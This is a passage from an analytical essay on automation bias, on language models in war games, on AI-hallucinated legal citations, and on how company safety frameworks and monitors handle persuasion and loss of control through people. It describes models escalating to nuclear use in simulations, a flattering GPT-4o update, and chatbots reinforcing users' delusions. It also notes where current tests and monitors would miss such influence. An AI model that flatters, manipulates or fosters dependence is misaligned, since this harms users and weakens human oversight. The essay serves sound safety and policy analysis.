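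### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can show how often people accept bad advice, unlike these cases, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. In an experiment run before language models were common in offices, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, with advice from a human or an AI system in some cases. They published the results in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to officers who identify aircraft for a living.

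*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts on estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, both alone and with an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI, the experts switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. They were right to switch 29 times, but 38 times, or in about 7% of the 560 assessments, they gave up a correct judgment. The rate must have been higher among assessments where the AI was wrong and the expert had been right, since the 560 include many others. Time pressure didn't make these mistakes more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

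Trials in which doctors used language models give a more mixed picture. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them:

- In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone.
- In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer.
- In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis both when it gave the first opinion and when it gave the second.

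Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in the trials that compared them. A hospital might conclude that the doctor's review adds nothing and stop paying for it. This would be a mistake if doctors sometimes make a good answer worse but occasionally catch a dangerous one, because an average score gives both the same weight.

### Whether expertise, explanations or accountability help

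Experts seem to check AI advice better than other people when the task is part of their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it had experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Many of the nine that found it paid online workers to judge things they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that these workers had no incentive to review the advice properly.

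Explanations are less dependable. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study in which clinicians became less accurate after seeing advice from a systematically biased AI system, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking an answer is easy compared with working it out alone. For example, a lawyer can look up a case in a minute if a chatbot cites it. A chatbot's explanation of why it expects a riot is much less helpful, because it may sound sensible even if the forecast is wrong. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance.

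Even people who can see a mistake may not correct it if doing so takes effort. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. Reviewers were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. A manager could reduce the first problem by giving reviewers more time. The second may be harder to address, because people who like AI may also be the ones who volunteer to introduce it.

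Accountability should make people more willing to put in that effort, and lawyers are unusually accountable because they sign their filings and judges can punish them. It doesn't always work. Masnick (2026) reports that lawyers for an American campaign group, already caught citing fake cases, filed a corrected brief that contained more of them. Judge Emadi's July 2026 *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* introduced a certification rule in one Georgia court, covering proposed orders as well as briefs. The rule makes clear who is to blame for a false citation, but a judge who signs a proposed order without looking up the cases will still miss it.

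### War games with language models

Armed forces keep their use of AI advice largely secret, so most of the public evidence comes from simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models control eight imaginary nations. All five models tended to escalate conflicts, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The study had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have done better.

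In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave 214 national security experts, working in teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate teams facing the same crisis. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but differed significantly on particular actions and could be more aggressive. The models' choices barely changed when the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. When the models simulated a discussion among the players before choosing, there was little real disagreement. A commander who asked a model to play a sceptical staff might therefore get something close to the same opinion from every simulated adviser.

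Newer models still seem prone to escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three of them play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give in to its opponent. Payne's games had no human players either, so they provide no human rate to compare with the 95%.

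In a real crisis, unlike in a simulation, intelligence officers, lawyers, ministers and allies would all see some of the advice, and they would know that people could die. None of these studies measured whether a commander would follow a model's recommendation. The more realistic danger is probably that a model would leave options off the list it gives a commander. If a model that never concedes in simulations also omits concessions from the list, a commander could examine every option carefully without considering a concession. But a model may well list an option that it wouldn't choose when playing a leader, and researchers could test this cheaply.

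### What the record of caught errors leaves out

Court cases provide the best running count of AI mistakes that someone noticed. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had recorded 2,334 cases involving AI-generated falsehoods by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. A little over halfway through the fourth quarter it was 117. At that pace the full quarter would reach about 200, although later additions could raise the number.

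Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better AI tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. The decline is more impressive because lawyers are using AI more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Most of the recorded cases involve people representing themselves. In those cases, somebody outside the court made the mistake and the court noticed it, which is how the system should work.

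Charlotin's database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material, so it misses errors that no court noticed. A few entries also concern people who decide cases. In April 2026, for example, a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that did not exist.

Invented sources are probably the easiest AI errors to catch, because an opposing lawyer has a reason to look for them and anyone can confirm that a case doesn't exist. Hicks notes that AI's legal mistakes also include arguments that hurt the client in ways that are hard to notice. Suppose a record of 100 errors contains 98 invented sources and two misleading omissions. If readers discover half of all invented sources but only one omission in a hundred, there were actually 196 invented sources and 200 omissions. Omissions would look rare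 in the record even though they were slightly more common.

People also made such mistakes before they had AI. The same West Midlands Police report gave the number of officers on duty at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam as 5,000, but Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200. They said they had mentioned 5,000 when discussing a different match, in Paris, so this error may have been an ordinary misunderstanding. It was harder to detect than the invented match because a reader would have had to ask the Dutch.

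An institution can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss in AI advice by planting some, as airports do when they test security staff with fake weapons. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, they catch about 60%. If they also find 12 real errors, there were probably about 20, and they missed about eight. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, which will be difficult to arrange when the error is an omission.

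### When an institution can still go back

The Georgia court and Deloitte both used AI badly, but they could fix their mistakes because they could still work without it. The court could correct its mistake quickly because judges there still know how to write an order without a prosecutor or a chatbot. Deloitte still had staff who could find real references.

A court can also reverse a decision after the institution has lost the means to undo it. The ruling on the humanities grants cancelled the termination letters but did not require the government to pay the money immediately. By then the administration had eliminated more than half of the agency's staff, according to the summary on Ground News. In the teenage pregnancy case, the judge blocked the new policy but did not restore about $67 million in grants that the department had already ended. Political decisions caused these losses, not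 reliance on AI, but an institution that cut its staff because AI could do their work would face the same problem.

A loss of skill can be harder to notice than a loss of staff, because an institution can fill every reviewer's post with people who can't tell when the AI is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which people who had fluent AI assistance felt they understood a lot but learned the least. The case of the doctors who became worse at finding growths after regularly using AI suggests that established experts can lose skill too. Some law schools are trying to prevent this. Berkeley now bars AI from most coursework, but its graduates will join firms where nearly every junior lawyer uses it.

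The longer an institution waits to train people who can check its AI's work, the longer it takes to recover that ability. Suppose a regulator has 100 such people, 8% of them leave each year, and it trains no replacements. About 50 remain after eight years and 19 after 20. If each can train one new person in five years, and nobody else leaves, the regulator could get from 50 back to 100 in five years. Starting from 19, it would need 15 years, because it would first have to train more teachers. During those years, the regulator would still receive the AI's work every day but have too few people to check it.

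## Whether current tests would detect loss of control through people

An institution that can no longer check an AI system's work depends on the system's developer to notice problems. Developers test their models before release and monitor them afterwards, but their tests for loss of control mostly cover what a model could do by itself.

### What a horizon test leaves out

The tasks METR uses to measure time horizons give the model nobody to persuade, although METR points out that most jobs involve dealing with other people. Every run starts afresh, so the model can't build a relationship with anyone over months. Each task also ends in success or failure, so a slight bias across all the model's conversations wouldn't change its score.

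A model's time horizon says little about its influence on people. GPT-4o had a short horizon, but it could shift strangers' political views, and its users got OpenAI to bring it back after the company withdrew it.

METR designed its measure for a different question, and anyone who treats weak autonomy as proof of safety is misusing it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists claims that the company might make to show that a misaligned model can't cause severe harm, such as that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, has no output channel, or can't persist for long enough. These claims are reasonable for a cyberattack, but a devoted user is an output channel and can persist for years. To make such claims about harm done through people, the company would also need evidence about its users.

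### How safety frameworks classify influence over people

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI's first, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Its highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest.

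In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list. It now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the capability closely.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could have done it with the tools of 2021.
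- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can repair it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

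The slow changes leading to a loss of control would meet the last criterion only once the loss was complete, because until then somebody could still undo them. The severity criterion is also a problem, because a society could lose control of its AI systems without thousands of deaths or any obvious financial cost.

In 2026, OpenAI addressed persuasion again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with new Californian and European laws. The framework treats harmful manipulation and loss of control as separate risks. It has three tiers for loss of control, and even the lowest describes a model that reliably completes complex, multi-step tasks. A short-horizon model might not reach that tier, no matter how many people depended on it. The framework has no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release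 may work better than testing before it.

OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Its August announcement of the change, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), focuses on monitoring, alignment and security, and does not mention persuasion. The new monitors look for things like unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. A model that persuaded someone would do none of these. In late September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

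Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. In the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, and severe harm could reasonably result. Of all the company thresholds, this one comes closest to covering loss of control through people, because it includes behaviour as well as belief and allows for influence that builds up over time. DeepMind marks it as exploratory.

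DeepMind classifies manipulation as misuse, which it defines as harm from "threat actors" who use a model's capabilities. Its separate threshold for models that might undermine human control depends on a model's situational awareness and its ability to get around basic oversight. A chatbot that made millions of people dependent on it because its training rewarded flattery might not fit either category, since no threat actor would be using it to cause harm and it would not need to evade oversight.

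The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, but none for persuasion as such. The misalignment threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed action and subterfuge. A short-horizon chatbot in a ministry could meet the first two conditions but may well not meet the third. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. It covers harmful manipulation in a separate compliance framework, published in December 2025, which sorts models into tiers for each risk (Anthropic).

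The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which can help developers of the most advanced general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act, lists harmful manipulation and loss of control as separate risks. Its description of manipulation includes influence on large populations and on people who make high-stakes decisions, which is an improvement on definitions that consider only victims. But like OpenAI's framework, it refers to "strategic" distortion of beliefs or behaviour, and it is unclear whether a tendency to distort them without a strategy would qualify.

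All these frameworks are also better suited to detecting new capabilities than other changes in a model's behavior. Google DeepMind reassesses a later version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers updates that might plausibly cross a capability threshold. Ten days after publishing that framework, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model more flattering but not noticeably more capable. An update like that could pass through either company's process without triggering a review.

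### A catastrophic risk or a product harm

Experts disagreed about OpenAI's decision. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also objected, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. But an AI safety researcher who spoke to Fortune anonymously thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service, partly because such persuasion is hard to test for before release.

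There are good reasons to treat manipulation as a product harm. Google DeepMind expects such harm to develop relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself, so it advises against very costly security for manipulative models. Kalla's eight-week experiment, in which covert arguments barely changed people's political views, also supports this treatment. A framework that covers every serious problem may also give too little attention to the worst ones. An engineered virus can kill people before anyone reports a problem, whereas a company can correct a flattering chatbot within days, as OpenAI did.

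The usual remedies for a bad product need a customer who knows that something went wrong and an authority that is willing to act. Users who depend on a chatbot may be its most satisfied customers and so may not see a problem. If staff at the regulator or the company rely on the same model's judgment, they may not act. Product rules can therefore deal with most of the harm to individuals and still miss the cases that matter most for control.

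OpenAI already has a category that would suit persuasion better. Besides the risks it tracks, the company keeps a list of capabilities to research, some of which do no severe damage directly but could weaken the safeguards against other dangers. People operate many of those safeguards, so a strong ability to persuade people seems to belong on the list. At present, the list covers persuasion only under "long-range autonomy", which includes social engineering that a model uses during a long series of its own actions.

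### What tests of conversation measure

Researchers outside these frameworks have built tests that come closer to testing for loss of control through people. Most were cited earlier for their findings. The tests differ in whether a real person can respond to the model, how long the contact lasts, and what the researchers record.

| Measurement | Who talks to the model | Length of contact | What it records |
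|---|---|---|---|
| METR's task horizon | Nobody | One task | Whether the model succeeds |
| SpiralBench | A simulated user | One conversation | The model's replies |
| DelusionEval | A real user's old messages | One excerpt | The model's replies |
| Ratings of Claude conversations | Real users | One conversation | Replies, and any effects that users mention |
| Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments | Paid participants | One session | Opinions, petitions and small sums of money |
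| Hackenburg and colleagues' charity experiment | Paid participants | One conversation | Donations, then and four and a half months later |
| Kalla's covert persuasion experiment | Paid participants | Eight weeks | Opinions |

None of these tests measures what people do over months of contact with a chatbot, and none follows people who were already attached to one. The tests of delusion are the most useful for comparing models and have found large differences, such as between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. But a good score means only that the model says fewer bad things to a user who can't react.

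Rare failures are also hard to find before release. If a failure occurs in a share r of conversations, the chance that a test of n ordinary conversations contains at least one is

1 − (1 − r)^n

In the study of Claude, about one conversation in 6,000 had severe potential to distort the user's actions. A test of 1,000 ordinary conversations would have a 15% chance of including one, and a developer would need about 18,000 for a 95% chance. Developers can find failures faster by starting from conversations that have already gone wrong, as DelusionEval does, but then they can't tell how common the failures are.

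Small, widespread effects are even harder to detect. In the earlier example, an invented chatbot raised everybody's chance of quitting their job from 30% to 31%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need to compare about 33,000 users of that chatbot with 33,000 users of a neutral one. Google DeepMind's nine manipulation experiments had about 10,000 participants in total. A company with hundreds of millions of users could assign enough of them to each chatbot in an afternoon, but it would have to wait a year to see who quit.

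OpenAI has good reason to prefer monitoring after release, but its effectiveness depends on what the monitoring is designed to detect. OpenAI's main example is influence operations, in which somebody uses the model to run a campaign. Software designed to detect users' campaigns could easily miss a bias in the model itself.

### Safeguards for users

Some safeguards act on the conversation or the user instead of the model. New York and California passed laws in 2025 that require companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. In New York, the chatbot must also remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they aren't talking to a person. California requires a similar reminder for users the company knows are minors, with a suggestion to take a break. From July 2027, companies must tell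 California each year how many crisis referrals they made. These counts will show how often the safeguard operated, but not what users did next.

Legislators wrote these rules to protect vulnerable people, so nobody should expect the rules to keep AI under human control. A director who consults a chatbot for five minutes every morning would never see a three-hour reminder. The reminder might interrupt someone's delusion, but the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations could bring the delusion back the next day.

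A chatbot's referral can fail, as it did with Jonathan Gavalas if Google's account is right. His death suggests that a warning is a weak safeguard if the same chatbot keeps contradicting it. But one death can't show that referrals don't work, because people who took the advice and recovered have no reason to sue.

Somewhat better evidence supports limiting memory or the length of conversations. In DelusionEval, the model failed more often to discourage self-harm when it could see more of the earlier messages. A shorter history might prevent some of these failures, though most of them occurred without the extra messages. Users can also get around such a limit by pasting in a saved file, and those most devoted to a persona already do.

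These limits would also make chatbots less useful to other people, such as those who use memory to avoid explaining a long project or illness every time they open the app. In the Danish psychiatric records, nearly as many patients seemed to benefit from a chatbot as showed signs of harm from one, and a strict limit on session length would apply equally to both groups.

The most drastic safeguard is to withdraw a model. Posts about spirals fell after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, but there was no comparison group, and people who stop posting haven't necessarily stopped believing. Everyone who still used the model lost it, including some who depended on it for work. Training a replacement that agrees with delusions less often takes less away from users, since they can still have memory and long conversations. But they lose the old model's warmth, which was why many of the people who protested wanted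 to keep it.
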